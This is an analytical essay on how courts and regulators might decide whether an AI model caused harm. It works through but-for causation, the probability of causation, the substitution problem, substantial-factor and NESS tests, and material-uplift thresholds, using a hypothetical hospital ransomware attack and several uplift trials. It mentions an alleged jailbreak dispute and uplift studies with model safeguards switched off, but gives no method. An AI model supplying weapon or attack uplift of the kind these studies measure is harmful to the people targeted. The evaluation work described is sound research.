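The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that models are too opaque for anyone to prove that a missing test or safeguard would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often require less proof of causation when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that jurors may infer that a careless act caused an accident if the act was wrongful because it made that kind of accident more likely. A licensing statute could allow the same inference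 against a developer that broke a safeguard condition.

### The probability of causation

Investigators can seldom be certain about an imagined world, so they need a probability. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define a "probability of necessity", the chance that an event would not have occurred without some factor, given that both the factor and the event did occur. This is the probability of causation. Let p1 be the chance that a plot succeeds with the model, and p0 the chance that it succeeds in the baseline world. Under two assumptions,

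probability of causation = (p1 − p0) / p1 = 1 − p0/p1.

Suppose 1,000 similar plotters use the model and 50 of them (5%) succeed. Without any AI, 20 (2%) would have succeeded. The other 30 successes depended on the model, so the chance that any one successful attack depended on it is 30 out of 50, or 60%. If the plotters would otherwise have used a rival model that gave them a 4% chance of success, 40 of the 50 would have succeeded anyway, and the figure for the same model and the same attacks falls to 20%.

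Suppose, in the same example, that good safeguards would have stopped three in four plotters from getting help, and the rest would still have had the full 5% chance.

| Baseline | p0 | Probability of causation (p1 = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | 60% |
| Model with safeguards, no rivals | 2.75% | 45% |
| Model absent, rival available | 4% | 20% |
| Model with safeguards, rival available | 4.25% | 15% |

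The last row shows that the safeguards baseline doesn't avoid the question about rivals, because a plotter whom the safeguards stop can go elsewhere.

The formula's first assumption is exogeneity, which means that the people who use the model have the same underlying chance of success as the people the investigator compares them with. This assumption often fails because criminals choose their tools. Suppose professionals write their own programs and succeed 6% of the time, while amateurs rely on the model and succeed 5% of the time. The right p0 is the rate at which these amateurs would have succeeded without the model, which might be 2%. Using the professionals' 6% instead would suggest that the model contributes nothing.

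Randomized trials, including the uplift trials that could supply p0 and p1, avoid this problem because the researcher decides who gets the model. They can still mislead about people who chose it for themselves. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with invented numbers for a lawsuit over a drug. In an experiment, 16 of every 1,000 people who took the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who did not, so the formula gives only a 12.5% chance that the drug caused a given death among those who took it. But when people decided for themselves, 2 of every 1,000 who chose the drug died, compared with 28 of every 1,000 who avoided it. Together, the two sets of data imply that the drug caused every death among those who chose it, because everyone who would have died without the drug had avoided it. A trial that uses students in place of criminals could go wrong in the same way, though probably not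 so badly.

The second assumption, monotonicity, is that the model never spoils a plot that would otherwise have succeeded. In practice it might, if it gives faulty code to someone who would have done better with an old program, or if the developer notices the plotter and calls the police. Suppose this happens to 10 of the 20 plotters who would have succeeded with no AI. Fifty plots still succeed with the model, but only 10 of those would have succeeded anyway, so the probability of causation rises from 60% to 80%. Without monotonicity, the formula gives only a minimum, and the true figure in this example could be anything from 60% to 100%.

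Oddly, this means that for a given number of successful attacks, the more plots a developer foils, the more likely it is that its model caused each successful attack. The probability of causation concerns a harm that has already happened and does not measure how dangerous a model is overall.

Three practical complications can change the figure a good deal:

- The percentages above take the attempt for granted. If half of the plotters would never have tried without AI, only 10 of the 1,000 would have succeeded, and the probability of causation is 80%.
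- Investigators may be unsure which model the thief used. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) gives a simple correction, which is to multiply the probability of causation by the probability that the exposure took place, given the harm. If investigators are 70% sure that he used this developer's model, 60% becomes 42%. Ramakrishnan points out that victims will find the use of a particular model harder to prove when its weights are open, since there may be no logs, so a causation requirement rewards the riskier kind of release.
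- Many harms come in degrees. Without the model, the thief might have reached 20 hospitals instead of 200. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends Tian and Pearl's method to outcomes of this kind, so that investigators can estimate the chance that the damage would have been smaller.

### Why "more likely than not" means doubling the risk

A plaintiff in a civil suit normally has to show that causation is more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50%. The formula gives more than 50% only when p1 is more than twice p0. The model in the example meets that standard when compared with no AI, because it gives plotters more than a 4% chance. To meet it when compared with the rival, the model would have to give them more than an 8% chance.

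Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a doubled risk, which they call a conservative reading of the standard because the true probability can be higher than the one the formula gives. The Restatement's comment on proof, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Restatement (Third) of Torts on General v. Specific Causation*, accepts the reasoning for group studies of disease but calls a fixed requirement of doubling "usually inappropriate". Evidence about the individual can raise or lower the figure. The thief's five months of failure suggest that his p0 was well below the average for plotters. If the police had found another criminal's finished program on his laptop, his p0 would have been far above that average.

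A model cannot double the success rate of a crime that already succeeds more than half the time. If scams succeed 60% of the time without AI, even a model that made every scam succeed would have a probability of causation of only 40%. A model that raises the success rate of scams from 60% to 90% adds 3,000 victims per 10,000 attempts, and its probability of causation is 33%. A model that raises the success rate of attacks on hospitals from 2% to 5% adds only 300 successful attacks per 10,000 attempts, but its probability of causation is 60%. A regulator that applied the more-likely-than-not standard to one victim at a time would therefore attribute none of the scams to the model.

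### When every developer can point to the others

Suppose three companies hold licenses for equally capable models, each of which would give a plotter a 5% chance of success. If a plotter uses the first company's model, he would have done just as well with either of the others. His chance of success without that model (p0) therefore equals his chance with it (p1), and the probability of causation is zero. The same is true of the other two companies' models. Of the 50 attacks that succeed among 1,000 plotters, 30 would not have happened in a world without AI, but none of the three models is a but-for cause of any of them.

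This is the substitution problem. It resembles the textbook case of two fires that merge and destroy a house, when either alone would have destroyed it. The difference is that both fires reached the house, while the rival models played no part in the harm. Legislators have three plausible ways to deal with this problem.

A statute could set the baseline. California's SB 53 partly does this by excluding from "catastrophic risk" any information that is already publicly accessible in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore point to a textbook but not to a rival's chatbot. The vetoed SB 1047, as quoted in the LessWrong post *my takes on sb 1047*, had a narrower version that disregarded only other "covered" models and their derivatives, so smaller models stayed in the baseline and would have raised it as they improved. It also counted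 only information that an "ordinary person" could reasonably access, so an obscure technical paper might not have helped the developer. The July FRONTIER Act arguably went the other way, since a rival's public chatbot could make the same assistance "publicly available" and so take it outside the bill's weapons clause.

A fixed baseline stops developers from avoiding blame by pointing to one another's models, and the regulator does not have to survey the market after every incident. Its main drawback is that a finding of causation would no longer show whether suspending the model would protect anyone. The drafting also leaves it unclear whether the source of attack instructions is the model that wrote them or the public forum where someone posted them. California's exclusion covers only information, so it would do little to resolve cases where an AI agent carries out the attack itself.

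Legislators could instead treat the licensed models as a group and ask whether the harm would have happened without any of them. Wright describes a New York case, *Warren v. Parkhurst*, in which 26 mill owners each discharged a little sewage into a creek. No single discharge would have done damage, but together they made the plaintiff's land useless. The court concluded that the mill owners had caused the injury together, though none had caused it individually. This reasoning fits a case in which a thief divides an attack into innocent-looking pieces and gives each piece to a different model. It fits less well if the thief used only one model, because all 26 mills had polluted the creek, and it would be unfair to suspend a model that took no part in the attack.

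The group question is still useful for choosing a rule for every licensee. Suppose plotters with only unlicensed models, such as foreign open-weight ones, would succeed 3% of the time. The probability of causation for the licensed group is then 40%. Requiring a new safeguard from all three companies could prevent up to 20 of the 50 attacks, while suspending any one model would prevent none.

The remaining option is to use a different test. Under Wright's NESS test, a model is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* traces the test to a 1985 article by Wright, which built on work by Hart and Honoré and by Mackie. The investigator looks for a set of conditions that actually existed and were together enough to produce the harm, then asks whether the set would still have been enough without the model.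 This gives the same answer as the but-for test if no other set of conditions was, or would have been, enough to produce the harm.

For the hospital attack, the set includes the thief's decision, the program, the weak defenses, the missing backup and the ambulance on its way. Without the program that the model wrote, the other conditions are not enough, so the model is a cause. A rival's model is not a cause, because it never wrote a program for the thief. Wright gives the parallel of a fire that would have burned a house down but arrived after another fire had already done so. Under NESS, it is therefore irrelevant that the thief could have used a rival's model. The test also excludes a model that only corrected the spelling in the ransom note, since the attack was complete without it. A missing safeguard can count as a cause. Wright's *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation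 on Liability* explains that an omission usually contributes through the failure of a process that would have prevented the harm.

The article *Causation and the Law* finds ambiguities in what Wright means by "necessary" and "sufficient". These could matter for AI, because conditions that give a plotter a 5% chance are not sufficient in any ordinary sense. An investigator would have to reconstruct the details that made this particular attack succeed. A more practical objection is that NESS counts too many things as causes. The thief's laptop and electricity supply pass the test as easily as the model does, so a regulator would need some other ground for reopening the developer's license.

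Wright considers substitutes at a later stage, as a limit on responsibility. A wrongdoer who caused a harm escapes liability if the harm would almost certainly have occurred without anyone's wrongful conduct, but normally has to prove this. Read literally, the limit would rarely help a developer whose model a criminal misused, because the crime is wrongful and the harm would not have happened without it. It could help the developer of a medical chatbot that gave bad advice to a patient whose illness would have killed him that day anyway. A licensing statute could borrow the order of Wright's questions without adopting his exact limit. The regulator would first find that the model contributed to the harm, and the developer could then try to prove that suspending the model would achieve nothing.

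### Which incidents the but-for test leaves out

The test rightly leaves out incidents that would have happened even if no comparable model had existed. For example, the thief might otherwise have bought his program from another criminal, or the model might have repeated a page from a textbook. Reopening the license over such an incident would not protect anyone, nor would a new rule for the whole industry.

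If the baseline includes rival models, the test wrongly excludes incidents that would have happened anyway only because another model could have taken this one's place. Such incidents are likely to become more common as developers catch up with one another, and a safeguard required of all developers might have prevented the harm. The test also misses attacks that a thief assembles from small pieces of help, each of which he could have replaced. When a regulator combines the test with the more-likely-than-not standard, the test also misses easy crimes that a model makes much more common, such as scams.

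The dispute over Fable 5 in June shows how similar the two kinds of case can be. Anthropic said that the software flaws in the demonstration were already known and that other public models could find them. If a criminal had exploited those flaws, the first point would have been a good reason to leave Fable 5's license unchanged, as long as he could have learned of the flaws without AI. The second point alone would have been a reason to examine the other models as well.

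## When is a model a substantial factor in a harm?

The substantial-factor test began as a fix for the but-for test, which fails when a harm has more than one sufficient cause. Jacob Anderson lost property to fire in October 1918, on a day when large fires swept northeastern Minnesota. He blamed a railway, whose engine had allegedly started a fire in a bog beside his land that August. The railway answered that other fires, of unknown origin, were also blowing towards his land. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld Anderson's verdict of $2,162.83 in *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway Co* (1920). It held that the railway could not escape liability by showing that its fire had united with one for which nobody was responsible, provided its own fire was a "material element" in the destruction. The jury instruction used the phrase "material or substantial element", according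 to Casebriefs' *Anderson v. Minneapolis, S. P. & S. S. M. R. Co*, a summary for law students.

In the textbook case of the two merging fires, the but-for test would clear a careless railway of liability because its fire happened to merge with another that would have done the same damage alone.

The rule had limits from early on. In *McCool v. Davis* (1925), the Minnesota Supreme Court thought a jury could regard some smaller fires as merely "swallowed up by the big fire". So a fire apparently had to do more than join a larger one to count as a material element in the disaster.

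A close AI equivalent would be a thief who runs two locking programs on the hospital's network on the same night, each written by a different developer's model. Either program alone would have locked the records, so neither model is a but-for cause, but both would count as causes under *Anderson*. If a third model wrote a clumsy script that reached only two computers, both already locked, its part looks more like that of a small fire absorbed by a much larger one.

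### The Restatement's version

The American Law Institute used "substantial factor" as its general term for a legal cause in its first two Restatements of Torts. Under section 431 of the second and more influential one, published in 1965, negligent conduct had to be a substantial factor in the harm to be its legal cause. Section 432 added that conduct ordinarily could not be a substantial factor if the harm would have happened without it. The only exception was when two forces were both "actively operating" and each was sufficient by itself to cause the harm.

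The thief could have used a rival model within the hour, but that model was not actively operating against the hospital, so the exception as the Restatement words it doesn't apply. The developer of the model he did use could then argue that the attack would have happened anyway. Only a looser version of the test, under which any more than trivial part in the harm is enough, avoids this substitution problem. A licensing statute that used the words "substantial factor" without defining them would leave both readings open.

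Section 433 listed three considerations for deciding whether a factor was substantial:

1. how many other factors contributed, and how much effect they had;
2. whether the conduct created a force that stayed active until the harm, or a situation that was harmless until some other force, for which the actor was not responsible, acted on it;
3. how much time passed.

The Pennsylvania Supreme Court's *Vattimo v. Lower Bucks Hospital, Inc.* shows how loosely judges can apply this list. A hospital admitted a man with paranoid schizophrenia and an abnormal fascination with fire, sedated him and left him unsupervised in a shared room. Within hours he allegedly set a fire, and the other patient died. The man and his parents sued the hospital. Justice Flaherty, writing for a divided court, went through the three considerations and found that a jury might reasonably call the hospital's conduct substantial.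 On the second, he said the hospital had arguably created forces in continuous operation, but one could as easily say that the situation it created was harmless until somebody set a fire.

The same ambiguity would arise in a license review. The developer would call the model a harmless situation because it does nothing until someone types a request. The victim's family would point to the weeks in which the model answered the thief's questions. An AI agent that runs an attack by itself for a week is much more clearly an active force.

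### Asbestos and dust

Courts stretched the test furthest for diseases with many possible sources. Charles Rutherford worked for 40 years at a naval shipyard in California, breathed asbestos dust from many companies' products, smoked about a pack a day for 30 years, and died of lung cancer. By the last phase of the trial, nearly all the defendants other than Owens-Illinois had settled. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois, Inc.* (1997), the California Supreme Court considered whether the company should have to prove that its product was not a cause.

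The court left the burden of proof with the plaintiffs but lightened it. They did not have to show that the company's fibers had started the tumor, only that exposure to its product was, in reasonable medical probability, a substantial factor in the total dose, and hence in the risk of cancer. The court reasoned that nobody could prove more than this, because scientists did not know whether every episode of scarring helps a tumor to form or whether a single group of fibers starts it, and in the second case nobody could ever identify the group. The court described the standard as broad and said that any contribution that is "more than negligible or theoretical" meets it.

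The jury put Owens-Illinois's share of the fault at 1.2%. The company still owed $177,047 for economic losses, but only $2,160 for noneconomic losses, because California divides only noneconomic damages by fault. A low threshold for causation is easier to accept when a later step can reduce the consequences. A regulator has such a step if it can impose a narrow condition on the license, but not if it can only revoke it.

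British judges reached similar results using the term "material contribution". In *Bonnington Castings v. Wardlaw* (1956), a Scottish appeal that English courts follow, a steelworker had fallen ill after inhaling silica dust from two sources. Most of the dust came from pneumatic hammers, and his employer had no practical way of removing it. The rest came from grinders whose extraction equipment the employer had carelessly let clog up. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the steelworker did not have to show that the grinders were the more likely source of his disease, because the disease came from the accumulated dust and both sources had added to it. Lord Reid said that any contribution too large to dismiss as trivial was material.

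In *Fairchild v. Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had each negligently exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. No one could prove whose asbestos had caused the disease. The House of Lords held that an employer's having materially increased the risk was enough to make it liable. Lord Bingham accepted that this might make an employer pay for a disease it hadn't caused, but thought it a greater injustice to leave the victims with nothing because more than one employer had wronged them.

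*Fairchild* left in place an earlier decision, *Wilsher v. Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), about a premature baby who lost his sight. Doctors had given him too much oxygen, but four conditions common in premature babies could also have blinded him. Showing that the doctors had added a possible cause of a different kind did not prove that the oxygen was responsible.

These cases correspond to three situations that an AI investigator could face:

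- The thief learns his trade over months from several models, each of which adds to his skill. This resembles *Bonnington*, and every model that taught him more than a trivial amount is a cause.
- He asks three models for the same piece of code, uses one answer and deletes the records. This resembles *Fairchild*. Each model raised the risk, although only one wrote the code.
- The code could have come from a model, an accomplice or a leaked criminal toolkit. This resembles *Wilsher*, and a finding that the model increased the risk should not be enough.

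The comparison with asbestos is weaker than it looks. Judges relaxed the rules because asbestos victims would otherwise have gone without compensation, whereas a license review compensates nobody. Ramakrishnan calls asbestos by far the most important practical example of courts relaxing the rules for this reason, and notes that they did it "sometimes opaquely". The equivalent reason in a license review would be that dangerous models would otherwise stay on sale, which is a sound reason only if the finding helps identify which models are dangerous.

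### The Supreme Court's refusal

American criminal law has been stricter about causation. Marcus Burrage sold a gram of heroin to Joshua Banka, who died after a binge that also included oxycodone and other drugs. Federal law set a minimum sentence of 20 years if death "results from" the use of the drug. Two experts testified that the heroin had contributed, but neither could say that Banka would have lived without it. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether a contributing cause was enough.

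In Burrage v. United States, the Supreme Court held that a user's death does not "result from" heroin merely because the heroin contributed to it, at least where the heroin would not have been enough to kill him by itself. Justice Scalia relied on ordinary English. People would say that a baseball team's 1–0 victory resulted from its first batter's home run, but nobody would say that of a 5–2 victory, although the run still counted. The Court also rejected the government's argument that the heroin was part of a combined intoxication that did cause the death, and it invoked the rule that courts read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favor.

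*Burrage* gives developers limited help because its reasoning is also an argument against reading a but-for test into the newer AI laws. Scalia observed that Congress could have written "contributes to" if it had wanted a looser link, and the newer laws use the phrase "materially contribute". The decision doesn't bind courts interpreting those laws either way, since it interpreted a federal criminal statute. A state court would look first to its own precedents, which in California include *Rutherford*.

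### Why the newest Restatement dropped the phrase

The Restatement (Third) abandoned "substantial factor", and Kafker explained why in the Massachusetts decision that followed it. The phrase can be too strict, because a standard Massachusetts instruction told jurors that the negligence had to be a "material and important ingredient" in the harm, so they might excuse a defendant whose small mistake was necessary for it. It can also be too lenient, because jurors who see that a nurse was seriously careless may call her carelessness substantial without considering whether it made a difference. The phrase also mixes the question of whether the negligence caused the harm with the question of who ought to be responsible.

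Section 27 of the Restatement replaces the substantial factor test in cases like the merging fires. If each of two acts would have been a but-for cause in the absence of the other, both are causes. This rule covers the thief who runs two locking programs, and a jury can apply it without weighing how important each act was. The Restatement excludes trivial causes at a later step, as a question of scope of liability.

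The substantial factor test still has defenders. A concurring opinion in the same case argued that the test made negligence trials fairer, and that telling jurors a harm can have several but-for causes amounted to a new "but-for plus" standard. Kafker replied that the concurrence had misunderstood the ordinary but-for test, which never required a single cause. He also doubted that it was fairer to deny an injured person recovery when the harm would not have happened without the defendant. Saunders, in a law review note, emphasizes that the court gave up decades of its own precedent. Creedon and Gazda (2021), in *Goodbye Substantial Contributing Factor*, report that the test still applies in Massachusetts to toxic substances.

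Kafker seems to have the stronger argument in ordinary cases. The defenders' case is stronger where nobody can reconstruct what each source contributed, which will often be true of AI incidents with missing logs. But the mixing of two questions that Kafker complains about is a real danger for a regulator. An official who feels that the thief deserves all the blame can write that the model "was not a substantial factor", and the sentence will look like a finding of fact.

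### Putting a number on a contribution

Most legal tests give a yes or a no. Two computer scientists, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a degree of responsibility instead. It is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the factor became decisive. A factor that was no cause at all scores zero. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six voters was already decisive, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If she wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote mattered, and the degree falls to 1/6.

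Suppose the thief used three models in the attack on the hospital. The result depends on how their contributions fitted together.

| What the three models did | k | Degree for each |
|---|---|---|
| Each wrote a complete program, and he ran all three | 2 | 1/3 |
| Each wrote one part, and any two parts were enough | 1 | 1/2 |
| Each wrote one part, and he needed all three | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, an investigator has to remove two programs before the third makes a difference to the outcome. In the last row, each model is a but-for cause. The degrees in that row add up to 3, so a regulator could not use them as shares of the blame to divide a fine. They are not probabilities either. If the logs are missing and investigators think the three rows are equally likely, they can average the degrees, which gives 11/18, or about 0.61.

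The formula counts the changes needed to make a model's contribution decisive, but does not account for the size of that contribution. Suppose one model wrote a complete program, and two others each wrote half of a second one. Removing either half makes the complete program decisive, so the first model scores 1/2. Removing the complete program makes each half decisive, so the other two also score 1/2, although each did half as much.

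The score is harder to settle when something else would have caused the same harm. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it first, but Billy's would otherwise have done so. Billy scores zero. Suzy scores 1 if the investigator may imagine that Billy's rock would have missed, and 1/2 if that is too unrealistic to consider. Similarly, if a thief had two equally good rival models in reserve, the model he used scores either 1 or 1/3. With nine rivals, it could score as low as 1/10. The investigator must still choose a baseline, but that choice can no longer reduce the score to zero, which is an improvement on the but-for test.

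The same paper defines a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility they should have expected before acting. For example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A developer's blame would depend on what it knew, or should have known, when it released the model. Neither measure accounts for the person's intentions or what else they could have done, and the paper says moral questions require considering both. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that accounts for what is normal or typical, because people are more likely to call an unusual event a cause.

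Writing the formula into a statute with a cutoff, such as 1/3, would be a mistake because lawyers would argue about how to draw the diagram. The formula is more useful as a discipline for investigators, because anyone who has to state k must first say which contributions were enough to cause the harm and which were spare.

### Questions for a licensing body

The case law suggests three questions that a regulator could answer in writing.

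Investigators would break the incident into steps and mark which ones the model did, which it helped with and which it had no part in. For the hospital, the steps might be choosing the target, getting into the network, writing the program, spreading it and demanding the money. *Rutherford* offers a parallel from asbestos litigation, where the relevant details included how long, how often and how intensely the worker was exposed to a product. Similarly, forty sessions with the model on the program would count for more than one question about it.

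**How hard was each step to replace?** The answer depends on what this particular thief could have done at the time. His five months of failed attempts suggest that he could not easily have replaced the program, but a finished one for sale at $50 on a forum he visited every day would suggest that he could. Under the looser version of the test, an easy substitute makes the model less important but doesn't automatically rule it out as a substantial factor.

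The regulator would record how close the model's step came to the harm, measured by how much work remained afterward and how long that work took. A ready-to-run program is closer to the harm than an encryption tutorial that a thief read two years earlier. The regulator would consider other people's intervening choices under scope of responsibility, because counting them here too would penalize the victim's side twice for the same fact.

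Four versions of the attack show how the answers might combine.

| Model's part | Hard to replace? | Work remaining | Likely finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the locking program | Yes, after five months of failure | Little | Substantial |
| Picked the hospital with the weakest defenses | Moderately | The whole attack | Arguable |
| Explained encryption two years earlier | No, textbooks cover it | Nearly everything | Not substantial |
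| Corrected the ransom note | No | None, but the records were already locked | Not substantial |

The last row shows why the first question has to include whether the step led to the harm, since the spelling help came very late in the scheme.

### Does the list just license discretion?

Critics would attack the second row of the table because two honest officials could disagree about it without either misreading the evidence. In *Burrage*, the government told the justices that its test excluded causes that were "too insubstantial" but could not say how substantial a cause had to be. Scalia asked whether it was enough for the heroin to have made death 50%, 15% or 5% more likely, and answered "Who knows."

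Section 434 of the Restatement (Second) divided this discretion between judge and jury. The judge decided whether reasonable people could differ about a factor's importance, and the jury decided whether the factor was substantial only if they could. A licensing agency has no jury, and the officials who investigate the developer may also decide what counts as substantial. They may have political reasons for wanting a particular answer, and developers have good reason to worry about that after the unexplained order against Anthropic in June.

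The but-for test also involves discretion, because an official has to choose the baseline. With a list of considerations, the official at least has to say which one was decisive, so a court can check whether the agency treated a similar incident the same way last year. *Burrage* also involved a mandatory prison sentence and proof beyond reasonable doubt, and precision is less necessary when a regulator is deciding whether to investigate.

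This reply is only partly convincing, because a list with no weights can justify almost any result in a close case, and officials can write careful reasons for a decision they made on other grounds. Lord Reid's approach would give them less discretion. If the factual finding were only that the model's part was more than trivial, most officials would agree on most incidents, including the second row of the table. They would then have to argue openly about how important that part was when they decide what the developer should answer for and what to do about its license. However, a great many incidents involving a popular model would pass this test, so a regulator could not sensibly suspend a license on that finding alone.

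## How much must a model add to an attacker's ability before it counts?

Under the material-uplift test, a model's contribution counts only if it significantly raised a person's chance of causing harm over some baseline; a contribution that is only more than trivial does not qualify. Safety researchers developed the idea to help decide whether a model was safe to release, so the evidence behind it comes mostly from volunteers rather than real attackers. A regulator that uses the test in a license review has to choose a measure and a baseline, then decide what results from volunteers imply about a particular attacker.

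Amazon researchers and outside weapons specialists give a typical definition in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). They define material uplift as the increase in an adversary's capability over what public research and tools, such as search engines and community forums, already make possible. The increase must be statistically significant and also large enough to matter, because a very large trial can detect even a trivial increase.

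### Four measures of uplift

Researchers can express the same increase in at least four ways:

- **Absolute difference:** the success rate with the model minus the rate without it, in percentage points.
- **Ratio:** the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it.
- **Time saved:** how much sooner people finish, among those who succeed.
- **Widening of the pool:** how many more people become able to cause the harm.

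Suppose that one model helps three groups of people to write a program that locks hospital records.

| Group | People | Success rate, without and with | Time needed, without and with | Difference | Ratio | Extra capable people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 100,000 | 0.1%, 1% | 12 months, 9 months | 0.9 points | 10 | 900 |
| Trained programmers | 1,000 | 20%, 35% | 4 months, 3 months | 15 points | 1.75 | 150 |
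| Professional criminals | 100 | 90%, 90% | 6 weeks, 1 week | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A rule that required the success rate to double would count only the model's help to amateurs. One that required a rise of ten percentage points would count only its help to trained programmers, and one that required the time taken to fall by half would count only its help to professionals. The number of capable people grows most among amateurs, but only because there are so many of them. If there were 10,000 amateurs instead of 100,000, the model would make 90 more of them capable, which is fewer than it adds among the programmers.

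The model's effect on professionals matters even though their success rate doesn't change. A gang that needs one week per program instead of six can write about 52 a year instead of about nine.

The ratio matters most for attributing a single attack, because the probability of causation depends on it alone. That probability is 90% for an amateur who succeeded and 43% for a trained programmer. But the ratio is a poor guide to the number of extra attacks, as the comparison between scams and hospital attacks showed. The pool measure is a better guide, and people often have it in mind when they warn about AI and crime. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), for example, warned that the models could significantly expand the number of people able to carry out cyberattacks. However, most newly capable people will never want to attack anyone, so the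 pool measure overstates the danger unless someone also estimates how many would try.

The threshold could also depend on how much the model lowers an attacker's costs. One suggestion in the debate over SB 1047 was that halving the cost of a weapon would probably not be a material contribution, because a determined terrorist would pay double, but that cutting the cost a hundredfold would be.

### From open models to safety frameworks

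The comparison with other resources became prominent in 2024, when researchers and officials debated whether developers should be allowed to publish model weights. Critics of open release pointed to dangerous answers that open models could give. Defenders replied that much of this material was already in textbooks or on the web, and that the proper measure was marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. In a report that July, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency assessed open models by their marginal risk and recommended monitoring them rather than restricting them.

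The best experiment then available supported the defenders. As Gupta and colleagues recount, the RAND Corporation randomly assigned 15 small teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability. But the models dated from summer 2023, and 15 teams are too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

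Developers have since written similar comparisons into their safety frameworks. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. OpenAI sets its thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the threshold for biology and chemistry, and a later OpenAI announcement states the one for the most dangerous cyber models.

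| Threshold | What the model must do | For whom | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help them make or obtain a weapon and deploy it, with potential for catastrophic damage | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Not stated |
| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | Substitute for scarce world-leading specialists | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
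| OpenAI, "High" in biology and chemistry | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Novices with a basic relevant background | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, "Critical" in cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems unaided, or devise and carry out a novel attack from a general goal | No particular user | Nothing |

The last threshold depends only on what the model can do, so it doesn't measure uplift. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without further mitigation. In April 2026, Google DeepMind announced an extra tier in some domains, called tracked capability levels, in a note added to an older post (2025).

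None of the thresholds in the table includes a number. Words such as "significantly" and "meaningful", like "materially" in the statutes, leave the developer to decide how much help is too much. The baseline can also differ between documents. Anthropic's policy mentions the AI models of 2023, but in a post on Fable 5's biology safeguards, Anthropic explained significant uplift as capabilities that a malicious actor "could not find anywhere else", a baseline that seems to include today's rival models. The company also compared Fable 5 with other public models in the June dispute over the alleged jailbreak. There may be good reasons for each choice, but a regulator relying on a developer's statement about uplift would have to check which baseline the developer used.

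Such statements are also weaker evidence than they seem, because developers often act before they are sure. When it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic applied stricter protections because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic science backgrounds. In the September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 without safeguards, Anthropic likewise treats the model "conservatively" as having crossed the threshold for known weapons, but concludes that it hasn't crossed the one for novel weapons. The statement about known weapons means only that the company was unwilling to assume the model was harmless, though a victim's lawyer would probably quote it as an admission. If a regulator punished developers for such caution, they would soon publish fewer cautious system cards.

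### What the trials found

The gains are large on problems that people can solve at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices difficult questions and design problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The control condition allowed only ordinary internet research, while the other also allowed several leading models from mid-2025. Novices with the models were 4.16 times more accurate than those without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with the models also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

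The comparison with experts is less reliable because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, and because the novices' results on the written tests came from ten people who each did many tasks. But the models alone often did better than the novices who used them, so a more skilled user might have gained more.

Gains in the laboratory are much smaller. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models with their safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked without instruction on five tasks that resembled the stages of producing a virus. The main measure was completion of three core tasks.

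Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%), so the main result was null. The AI group did better on most secondary measures. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Pooling all the tasks in a statistical model gave an estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

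The null result offers limited reassurance. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing them. Developers have also released much stronger models since then. But the result shows that a model's exam scores can be a poor predictor of how well a novice using it will perform in a laboratory. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

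Gupta and colleagues studied attack planning, which lies between answering questions and laboratory work. They recruited people with some relevant education but no completed degree in the field, and gave them scenarios intended to cause at least 100 casualties. One group planned with a search engine, another with the model, and a third with a search engine on the first day before revising the plan with the model on the second. This design separates help with a new plan from help with an existing one. Experts who did not know which group had written a plan judged its accuracy, completeness and chance of success. The study confirmed material uplift for radiological weapons, but not for chemical, biological or nuclear ones.

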